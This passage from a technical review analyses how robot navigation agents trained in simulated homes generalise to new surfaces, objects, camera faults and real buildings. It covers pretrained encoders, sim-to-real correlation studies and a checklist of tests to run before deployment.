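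They compared eight types of agent, with five seeds per house. This made 200 agents, each trained for 300,000 steps. Five types used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common model-free method. One of these learned its image encoder from scratch, another did the same with shifted colours, and the other three used frozen MAE, DINOv2 or I-JEPA encoders. I-JEPA had been trained to predict the codes of missing image regions. The remaining three types were world-model agents: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, and TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 features. DreamerV3, like its predecessor DreamerV2, learns to rebuild the camera image. TD-MPC2 predicts only codes, rewards and future value, and plans by comparing many short sequences of actions.

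Averaged over the eight types, success was 94% in the unaltered houses and 94% with added clutter. It was 92% with new lighting, 90% with new non-goal objects, 89% with a new sky, 86% with a new goal object and 66% with new surfaces. The averages hide large differences between agents:

| Agent | Unaltered | New sky | New goal object | New surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94% | 75% | 58% | 59% | 29% |
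| PPO, shifted colours | 93% | 87% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| PPO on I-JEPA | 89% | 90% | 82% | 53% | 37% |
| PPO on MAE | 92% | 86% | 87% | 47% | 25% |
| PPO on DINOv2 | 92% | 91% | 90% | 72% | 66% |
| DreamerV3 | 91% | 91% | 98% | 71% | 67% |
| TD-MPC2 | 99% | 93% | 98% | 75% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 89% | 83% |

Every column except the last leaves out five DreamerV3 runs in which the agent never learned its house. "All changes" keeps the original goal object in the one house where the team had no replacement for it.

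New surfaces hurt every agent more than any other change did, except that a new goal object hurt PPO about as much. PPO had apparently learned to look for one particular bed or fridge rather than beds or fridges in general. The new goal objects also had slightly different shapes, which moved the nearest point of the goal by up to 0.49 m. But in the house with the largest shift, PPO's success fell from 94% to 33% while TD-MPC2's stayed at 99%, so the shift can't be the main cause of PPO's drop.

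TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 scored highest under the full change, at 83%. Three runs of this test gave 80%, 81% and 83%. The results varied because the agent chooses its actions partly at random, so differences of two or three points between world-model agents here mean little.

### Why the separate losses did not add up

Tested separately, the changes lowered PPO's success rate by a total of 94 points, enough to leave it with no successes. Together, they lowered it by 64 points. The 94-point total counts some failures twice. If either a repainted hallway or a new bed would make the agent fail an episode, that episode counts toward both separate drops but only once toward the combined drop.

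A fairer prediction comes from multiplying together the shares of success that remain after each change, which assumes that the changes cause failures independently. For PPO this gives about 28%, close to the measured 29%. PPO's losses therefore overlap about as much as expected by chance, and there is little sign that one change made another worse.

TD-MPC2, by contrast, lost 45 points under the full change, but its losses from the separate changes sum to 34. Multiplying the shares of its success that survived each change predicts a success rate of about 68%, above the 53% it reached in that evaluation. In the house with the television, each single change left it with at least 86%, but all of them together left it with 31%. This resembles agent A in the invented example. TD-MPC2 may have had several cues for finding its way and been able to do without any one of them.

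The apparent size of a loss also depends on the order of the changes. New surfaces alone lowered PPO's success rate by 35 points, but by only 15 when the team added them last, after the other changes had already cut it to 44%. A tester who adds changes one at a time and attributes each new drop to the latest change will underrate the later ones. It is better to measure each change separately against the unaltered scene and then run the full combination.

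### Image distance as a guide

Testers would save time if they could predict how much a change will hurt the agent's performance from how much it alters the camera images. Srivastava and colleagues tried this by using the earth mover's distance to compare the colour distributions of the images before and after each change. This distance is the average amount by which pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, must shift to turn one distribution into the other.

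Across all changes, the rank correlation between this distance and the average drop in success within a house was 0.73. Most of that correlation arises because repainting produced both the largest distances and the largest drops. The correlation was only 0.37 among changes without repainting and 0.11 among changes with it.

Individual cases show how unreliable the measure is. PPO lost 36 points when the goal object was replaced, although this shifted the colours by about 1 level. It lost almost nothing under new lighting, which shifted them by about 5 levels. The new sky also shifted them by about 5 levels, but PPO lost 19 points, perhaps because the sky changed the colour balance indoors while the new lighting mostly changed brightness. The agent trained with shifted colours lost only 6 points under the new sky, which supports this explanation.

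A distance between images cannot reflect what the changed pixels show. A fridge may cover few pixels, but an agent searching for the fridge depends on them. Comparing images pixel by pixel worked better (a correlation of 0.86 over all changes) because it keeps some information about where the change is. A tester should still run the agent instead of relying on either measure.

### Differences between houses

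The effect of new surfaces varied widely between the five houses. Averaged over agent types, repainting lowered performance by 9, 11, 31, 32 and 58 points. Image distance does not explain these differences, because two of the repaints shifted the colours by almost the same amount (8.3 and 8.5 levels), but performance fell by 9 points in one house and 31 in the other.

If each house counts as one observation, the average loss from new surfaces is 28 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 53. New surfaces therefore very probably hurt performance in houses like these, but the loss in a sixth house could be quite different from 28 points. The ranking of the changes is more certain. With any one house left out, new surfaces still cause an average loss of at least 21 points, and no other single change causes more than 10.

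Even TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 had trouble in the worst house, where repainting lowered its success from 100% to 70% and the full change lowered it to between 38% and 50%. In three of the other houses, repainting lowered its success by at most 4 percentage points.

Each house had only one repaint, so a large loss may be due to a difficult house or a difficult repaint. Testing each house with five different repaints would separate the two causes without further training. For the same reason, an iGibson test should use several sets of held-out materials for every scene.

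### Whether pretrained encoders help world-model agents

DINOv2 features raised TD-MPC2's success under the full change from 51% to 83%. Earlier studies of such encoders in world-model agents disagree. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schneider, Krug and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with a range of frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks, mostly in robot control. Agents that learned their encoder from scratch did better than nearly all the others on both familiar and new images.

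Schneider and colleagues traced the problem to reward prediction. The agents with pretrained encoders predicted the next state about as well as the others but predicted rewards less accurately. Agents with larger reward errors tended to do worse at the task (correlation −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state were only weakly related to performance (−0.22). A general image network is not trained to keep the details that determine reward in a particular task, and it cannot learn to keep them if its weights are frozen.

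In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) repeated part of this work with DreamerV3 and then made the test harder. With new objects in new positions on a table, the agent trained from scratch did best again, but when the table also had a darker wood texture, it did worse than an agent acting at random. An agent with a DINOv2 encoder, frozen except for the last quarter of its layers, lost 28% of its performance. In a driving task, bad weather reduced performance by 79–87% for the agent trained from scratch and by 6–33% for one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder.

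The two studies' results are consistent, given what varied in training. Schneider and colleagues used 80% of the possible colours, sizes and objects for training and 20% for testing. Their agents saw many colours in training, so an encoder trained from scratch could learn to ignore colour. The harder tests of Jones and colleagues changed the table texture and the weather, which had been constant or nearly constant in training, so nothing in training taught the encoder to ignore them.

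*Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) includes an experiment in the video game Doom. Agents trained from scratch scored highest when the training textures were varied and resembled those in the test. When the training textures varied little or not at all, these agents failed on new textures, while agents with pretrained features handled them.

Srivastava and colleagues trained in houses whose appearance never changed, so their result belongs with the harder tests. They list three possible reasons why it differs from that of Schneider and colleagues: the variation in training, the type of images, and the single linear layer through which the frozen features entered the agent. The single layer is an unlikely reason, because Schneider and colleagues found that extra layers made a negligible difference, and Jones and colleagues found large benefits with a simple linear connection.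 The type of images may play some part, but variation in training is the best-supported reason, because adding a new texture in the same simulator reversed the ranking in the table experiment.

Pretrained encoders also vary too much to be treated as one category. With a PPO policy, DINOv2 features kept success at 72% on new surfaces, but MAE and I-JEPA features did worse than an encoder trained from scratch. The iGibson results also vary, from the large gain with Grounding DINO to DINOv2's weak score on textured floors. Part of TD-MPC2's gain may come from image resolution rather than pretraining, because the version with DINOv2 received images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64.

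A good pretrained encoder is probably worth using for an iGibson agent that will train in a few scenes with fixed materials. If training randomises materials over the range expected in the test, an encoder trained from scratch may do as well or better. Fine-tuning every layer of a pretrained encoder is risky, since Jones and colleagues found that agents trained this way failed with the new table texture much like those trained from scratch. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) offers a compromise by adding a small trainable encoder on top of features such as DINOv2's to filter out details irrelevant to the task.

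### What carries over to iGibson

Srivastava and colleagues' procedure applies here almost unchanged. iGibson can list the reachable positions in a scene and compute shortest routes, so a tester can run the same kind of checks on each altered scene. However, the documented function randomises all of a scene's objects at once, so changing only the floors would probably take some extra code.

Surfaces probably matter most for colour-camera agents in iGibson too, because walls and floors fill much of the view in any home. The size of the effect does not carry over, though, because each ProcTHOR agent trained in one house with one set of surfaces, while most iGibson agents train in eight to twelve scenes, often with randomised materials.

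The goal-object result concerns only object navigation. It is relevant to Fan and colleagues' lamp task, where the lamp changed along with the rooms, so the lamp rather than the rooms may have caused some of the failures.

The largest gap is that the layouts never changed. With one house and one fixed goal, an agent may partly memorise where the goal is and use the wallpaper to work out its own position, a possibility Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. A repaint would then remove landmarks that an agent in a new home would never have had, so performance could drop more or less in a known home than in a new one. The experiment tested the two conditions with known scenes but neither of the two with new scenes.

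Some evidence on layouts comes from other simulators. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), policies trained in a single arrangement of walls succeeded in more than 90% of episodes there but did worse in more complex arrangements. A policy trained in several arrangements averaged about 95% in three new ones. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compared policies trained on one kind of generated map with one trained on all kinds. On four example maps, each specialist failed at least once, while the combined policy reached the goal every time. One specialist, trained in maze corridors, drove too fast and circled the goal. Neither experiment crossed new layouts with new textures, so the size of the interaction between layout and texture in iGibson remains unknown.

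This measurement requires only the four conditions and a trained agent. If new textures greatly reduce performance, the tester can then change surfaces, furniture and lighting one at a time. If new scenes reduce it more, further work on textures can wait until the agent has trained in more floor plans.

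## From unseen simulated homes to real ones

In a typical iGibson test, the rooms and surfaces may be new to the agent, but the camera lens is always clean, the motors always work, nobody walks through the room, and the simulator supplies the exact position of the goal. These conditions are not guaranteed in a real home. Only a few experiments link iGibson training to real buildings or real robots, and some of them still use most of the simulator.

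### Scans of real buildings

The smallest step is to replace iGibson's artist-made textures with photographed ones. Poudel and colleagues trained ReCoRe and three other agents in iGibson and tested them in five of the original Gibson scans. The table compares the results with those from the held-out iGibson homes. Ihlen, the only building in both tests, has its own columns:

| Agent at 500,000 steps | iGibson, three held-out scenes | Five Gibson scans | Ihlen_0_int in iGibson | Ihlen scan |
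|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRe | 59.7% | 71.9% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| DreamerV2 on frozen Grounding DINO | 50.0% | 60.3% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| CURL | 31.4% | 36.7% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| RAD | 36.3% | 30.2% | 48.8% | 26.4% |

(CURL's five scan scores average 37.8%, slightly more than the 36.7% in the paper.)

Three of the four agents did better in the scans than in iGibson, but the iGibson average includes Ihlen_1_int, where every agent did badly, so the higher scores don't show that real surfaces are easier. Comparing results for Ihlen alone is fairer, although the paper doesn't specify which floor of the scan it used. If it was the floor that Ihlen_0_int copies, photographed surfaces lowered the scores of ReCoRe and the Grounding DINO agent by about 1 point each, CURL's by 4 and RAD's by 22. RAD also did better than CURL in iGibson but worse in the scans.

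ReCoRe led the Grounding DINO agent by 13 to 15 points in four scans and by 0.8 points in the fifth. If each building counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the average lead is about 4 to 19 points. This is stronger evidence than the iGibson test gave, because the scans come from five different buildings.

The experiment tests perception only. The robot and its controller stayed in the simulator, and the agent still received exact positions. Its camera images were renderings of the scans, in which a neural network had filled holes and corrected other flaws.

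### A LiDAR policy in its own training apartment

Shen and colleagues went further and tested a policy on a real robot. The policy uses a 512-beam LiDAR scan, the robot's speeds and the goal's position, without a camera or waypoints. They trained it in Rs_int because they had access to the real apartment that this scene copies, then ran it unchanged on a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot, with a LiDAR sensor on top. The policy reached 33% of its goals in the simulated apartment and 24% in the real one.

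The drop of 9 points is a rough figure because the paper doesn't give the number of real runs. If there were 25 runs, six successes would make 24%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 45%. If there were 100 runs with 24 successes, the interval would be about 16% to 34%. Both intervals include the simulated score, so the true drop could be close to zero.

The policy failed on mostly the same start-goal pairs in the simulated apartment and the real one, so the simulator seems to reproduce much of what makes a route difficult for this policy.

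The result provides little evidence about unseen homes, because the policy had trained on the same floor plan and textures don't affect LiDAR. The real sensor and motors were new to the policy, as were the exact shapes of the furniture, since iGibson uses substitute furniture models. The score would probably have been even lower in an unfamiliar apartment.

### Ten trials with a colour camera

The test by Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues comes closest to what most iGibson users do, because the robot had a colour camera and drove in places it had not trained in. They ran the policy with the LiDAR-guided encoder on a Limo Pro, a small mobile robot, without further training. In ten trials, it succeeded 60% of the time indoors and 40% outdoors. In new simulated scenes, it scored 68.7% indoors and 60.9% outdoors.

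The paper doesn't state how many trials took place in each setting. If ten is the total, the only division that produces exactly these percentages is five and five, with three successes indoors and two outdoors. The exact 95% interval for three successes in five trials runs between the two success rates that satisfy

$$P(X \ge 3 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 3 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

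where X is the number of successes in five trials. The solutions are about 15% and 95%. For two successes in five, the interval is about 5% to 85%. Even if the team ran ten trials in each setting, the intervals would still be about 26% to 88% and 12% to 74%.

These results show that the policy can sometimes work on a real robot, which is all the paper claims. They can't show whether the policy did worse on the robot than in simulation, or worse outdoors than indoors.

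Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle the policy had not encountered before, such as a small square kerb. Testing with new floor textures and floor plans would not have exposed this weakness, because neither adds a new type of obstacle. The robot also sometimes reversed near the goal. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which penalised reversing and turning equally, so backing up could incur a smaller penalty than turning around.

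### Do better simulated scores mean better real ones?

A simulator whose scores are too high can still be useful if the agents that do best in it also do best on a real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested this for PointGoal navigation. They set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room and scanned each arrangement. Nine agents then drove the same routes in the Habitat simulator and on a LoCoBot. The 405 real-world runs took about 40 hours.

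They measured the agreement with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the simulated scores s and the real scores r:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2 \, \sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, while a value near 0 means simulated scores don't help predict real ones.

Under the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.60 for SPL but 0.18 for success rate. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Much of the mismatch arose because Habitat let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. The agents had learned to take shortcuts this way, but the real robot stopped on contact. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the simulated test, the correlations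 rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL.

Those two figures are somewhat optimistic because the team tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise and chose the best one using the same nine agents and real runs. With only nine agents, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 is also wide, about 0.4 to 0.97.

The high correlations also come from a replica of the room where the robot drove, whereas an iGibson tester usually has scores from other homes. The paper lists each agent's SPL in a set of Gibson validation homes, so these scores can be compared with SPL in the real room too. The correlation calculated from them is only about 0.24 with sliding off and about 0.74 with sliding on. Both values are very uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. Much of the low value is due to three agents that had trained with sliding. They did poorly in the furnished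 homes without sliding but well in the laboratory, perhaps because one open room has fewer tight corners. A good average over other homes is therefore weaker evidence about a particular building than a good score in a copy of it.

Later studies differ on how well simulated scores predict real ones, partly because they cover different tasks. In robot manipulation, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models on manipulation tasks and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58. All nine did worse in reality, especially on tasks that required precise alignment or complicated contact. Nobody appears to have published such a correlation for navigation in iGibson, and figures from other simulators cannot be used in its place.

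*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Pearson correlation is unstable when agents have similar real scores. It recommends also checking the ranking, and giving more weight to ranking mistakes between agents whose real scores differ a lot. In the laboratory experiment, with sliding on, the simulator misordered or tied nine of the 36 pairs of agents, and the real SPL of the agents in those pairs differed by up to 0.20. With sliding off, it misordered or tied five pairs, and the difference was at most 0.09. A tester who relied on the simulator with sliding off would sometimes pick the worse agent, but the loss in real SPL would be small.

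Kadian and colleagues list Gibson, iGibson's predecessor, among the simulators that allow sliding. In iGibson, a tester can steer the robot into a wall at an angle to see whether it slides, and then rescore the held-out episodes, counting every collision as a failure.

### Camera faults and motion errors

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNav*, measured what happens when the hardware misbehaves. They trained agents in 60 simulated apartments without any faults and tested them in 15 others, with and without faults. These are the PointGoal success rates, with camera faults at their most severe setting wherever the severity could vary:

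| Condition in the test | Colour camera | Colour and depth cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% |
| Image out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% |
| Field of view halved | 42.5% | 89.1% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% |
| Robot drifts to one side | 95.7% | 93.4% |
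| Robot cannot turn in one direction | 20.6% | 20.6% |

The agents scored almost perfectly in apartments they had never seen, but dirt on the lens made them fail two thirds of episodes there. A high score in unseen homes therefore does not show that an agent can cope with a dirty camera. Adding a depth camera nearly removed this problem, but the test only put faults in the colour images, and a depth camera on a real robot can fail too.

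With drift, success fell by only 3 points, but the average number of failed movements per episode, which in this simulator come from collisions, rose from 2.6 to 11.8. The simulated agent could carry on after a collision, but a real robot might damage the furniture or itself, or a safety system might stop it.

Object navigation was more fragile than PointGoal navigation. With a colour camera, low light cut object navigation success from 31.1% to 10.8% but barely affected PointGoal agents. One reason is that the agent has to decide when it has found the object. Ending each episode automatically once the target was in range raised success by 7 percentage points when there were no faults, and by 14 when the image was out of focus and the robot drifted. iGibson's sample PointGoal and lamp tasks both end this way, so their scores don't measure how well an agent decides when to stop, which a real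 robot has to do.

Data augmentation helped with some faults but not others. Random cropping, shifting and colour changes during training raised success with a halved field of view from 42.5% to 71.7%, but lowered success with a dirty lens from 33.6% to 23.9%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also let agents adapt for about 166,000 steps in the test apartments with the faults present. The agents received no rewards during this time and instead learned to predict how an image had been rotated. This raised success with a dirty lens to 61.1% but lowered it with a cracked lens from 82.1% to 60.4%. Testers should therefore measure each likely fault separately.

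### Training for one particular home

Some researchers train an agent for the specific home where it will work rather than for homes in general. In *Phone2Proc* (2023), Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues scanned a building with a phone to record its walls and large furniture. They then generated 1,000 simulated versions of it with different materials, lighting, small objects and clutter, and continued training an object navigation agent in them.

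The agent pretrained in 10,000 ProcTHOR houses succeeded in 34.7% of trials in five real places, including two apartments and a cafeteria. After the extra training, it succeeded in 70.7%. Each figure comes from 75 trials with a colour camera. The gain ranged from 13 points in the cafeteria to 47 points in two of the apartment settings. If each place counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the average gain is about 19 to 53 points.

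A digital artist spent five days making an exact copy of one of the apartments. An agent trained in that copy succeeded every time in simulation, but in the real apartment it succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, the same as the agent trained on variations of the quick phone scan. The agent trained in the copy had memorised where things were, so it failed when the researchers moved a target object by 1.5 m, shifted the furniture, added clutter or had people walk around. The agent trained on variations still found its target. The researchers tried most of these changes on only one target, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

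The test of a camera change was more extensive, with 15 trials per agent. Both agents trained with a tall field of view and were tested with a shorter one. The agent trained on the exact copy succeeded in 26.7% of trials, and the agent trained on variations succeeded in 66.7%.

*EmbodiedSplat* (Chhablani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used phone recordings to build detailed 3D copies of rooms at a university. Its agent has to find the place shown in a photograph. After pretraining on 800 scans of real buildings, mostly apartments, the agent succeeded in 83% of episodes in other scans from the same collection. In the copies of the university rooms, it succeeded in 85% and 88% of episodes in two small conference rooms, but only 53% in a classroom and 50% in a lounge. The average on the collection's unseen scans was therefore a poor guide to performance in the two larger rooms.

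Further training in the copies raised real-world success by 20 points over the agent pretrained on scans, and by 40 points over one pretrained on the artificial HSSD houses. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.87 to 0.97. As in the laboratory experiment, the simulated scores came from copies of the places where the robot drove.

A home is no longer unseen if the agent has trained on a copy of it, so comparisons of methods should not mix the agent's score there with scores from held-out homes. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only needs a robot to work in one building.

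Both projects mostly capture a home as it is at one moment. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habitat-GS* that current simulators' poor support for moving people limits how well agents perform in occupied buildings, and they add realistic moving figures to Habitat. *ReaDy-Go* (2026) simulates a specific place with moving obstacles.

### Large navigation models on real robots

Real-world tests from 2026 don't show that large models trained on recordings from many robots or on written directions make these precautions unnecessary. *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026) tested two models that follow instructions, on routes that averaged about 12 m and passed through at least two areas of a building. Although stopping within 3 m of the target area counted as success, one model succeeded in 2 of 25 episodes and the other, which also receives a floor plan, succeeded in 6.

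The second model's 24% is close to its 28.8% in unseen simulated buildings, which the paper presents as a sign of good transfer. The evidence is weak because the 25 episodes covered only five routes, with five attempts at each. Even if all 25 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 45%.

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) ran five navigation models on two kinds of robot in five real environments. They criticise earlier evaluations for relying almost entirely on success rate, which doesn't show collisions or poor routes. Their own tests also measure the path and add motion blur and sun flare to the images. The same criticism applies to an iGibson test that reports only SR and SPL.

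### Tests to add before deployment

A tester with a good held-out iGibson score can work through the remaining risks in order of cost:

1. **Collisions.** Score the existing episodes again with every collision as a failure, and report the number of collisions per episode.
2. **Stopping.** Require the agent to signal that it has arrived, if the real robot will have to do so.
3. **Hardware.** Repeat the episodes with the real camera's field of view, a dirty lens, blur, low light and drift.
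4. **Position errors.** Add realistic errors to the goal position. Kadian and colleagues measured an average error of about 40 cm from wheel and motion sensors, compared with 7 cm from LiDAR. iGibson's sample task counts arrival within 36 cm, so a robot without LiDAR could miss the goal just because it has misjudged its own position.
5. **Changes in the home.** Move the furniture, scatter small objects on the floor and add pedestrians.
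6. **The target building.** Scan it and test the agent in the copy, first without any extra training. If the score is low, train on many variations of the scan.
7. **Real runs.** Test at least two or three agents on the same routes in the copy and in the building, to see whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

The last step needs more runs than most of the studies above could afford. To estimate a success rate of about 70% to within 10 points, a tester needs

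$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1^2} \approx 81$$

independent runs. At six minutes each, the pace in the laboratory experiment, this takes about eight hours per agent. The runs should cover many different routes.

Detecting rare accidents takes far more testing. If a robot completes n runs without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30 accident-free runs, the rate could still be one in ten, and lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 accident-free runs. A robot that shares a home with people should also have an emergency stop that works independently of the learned policy.
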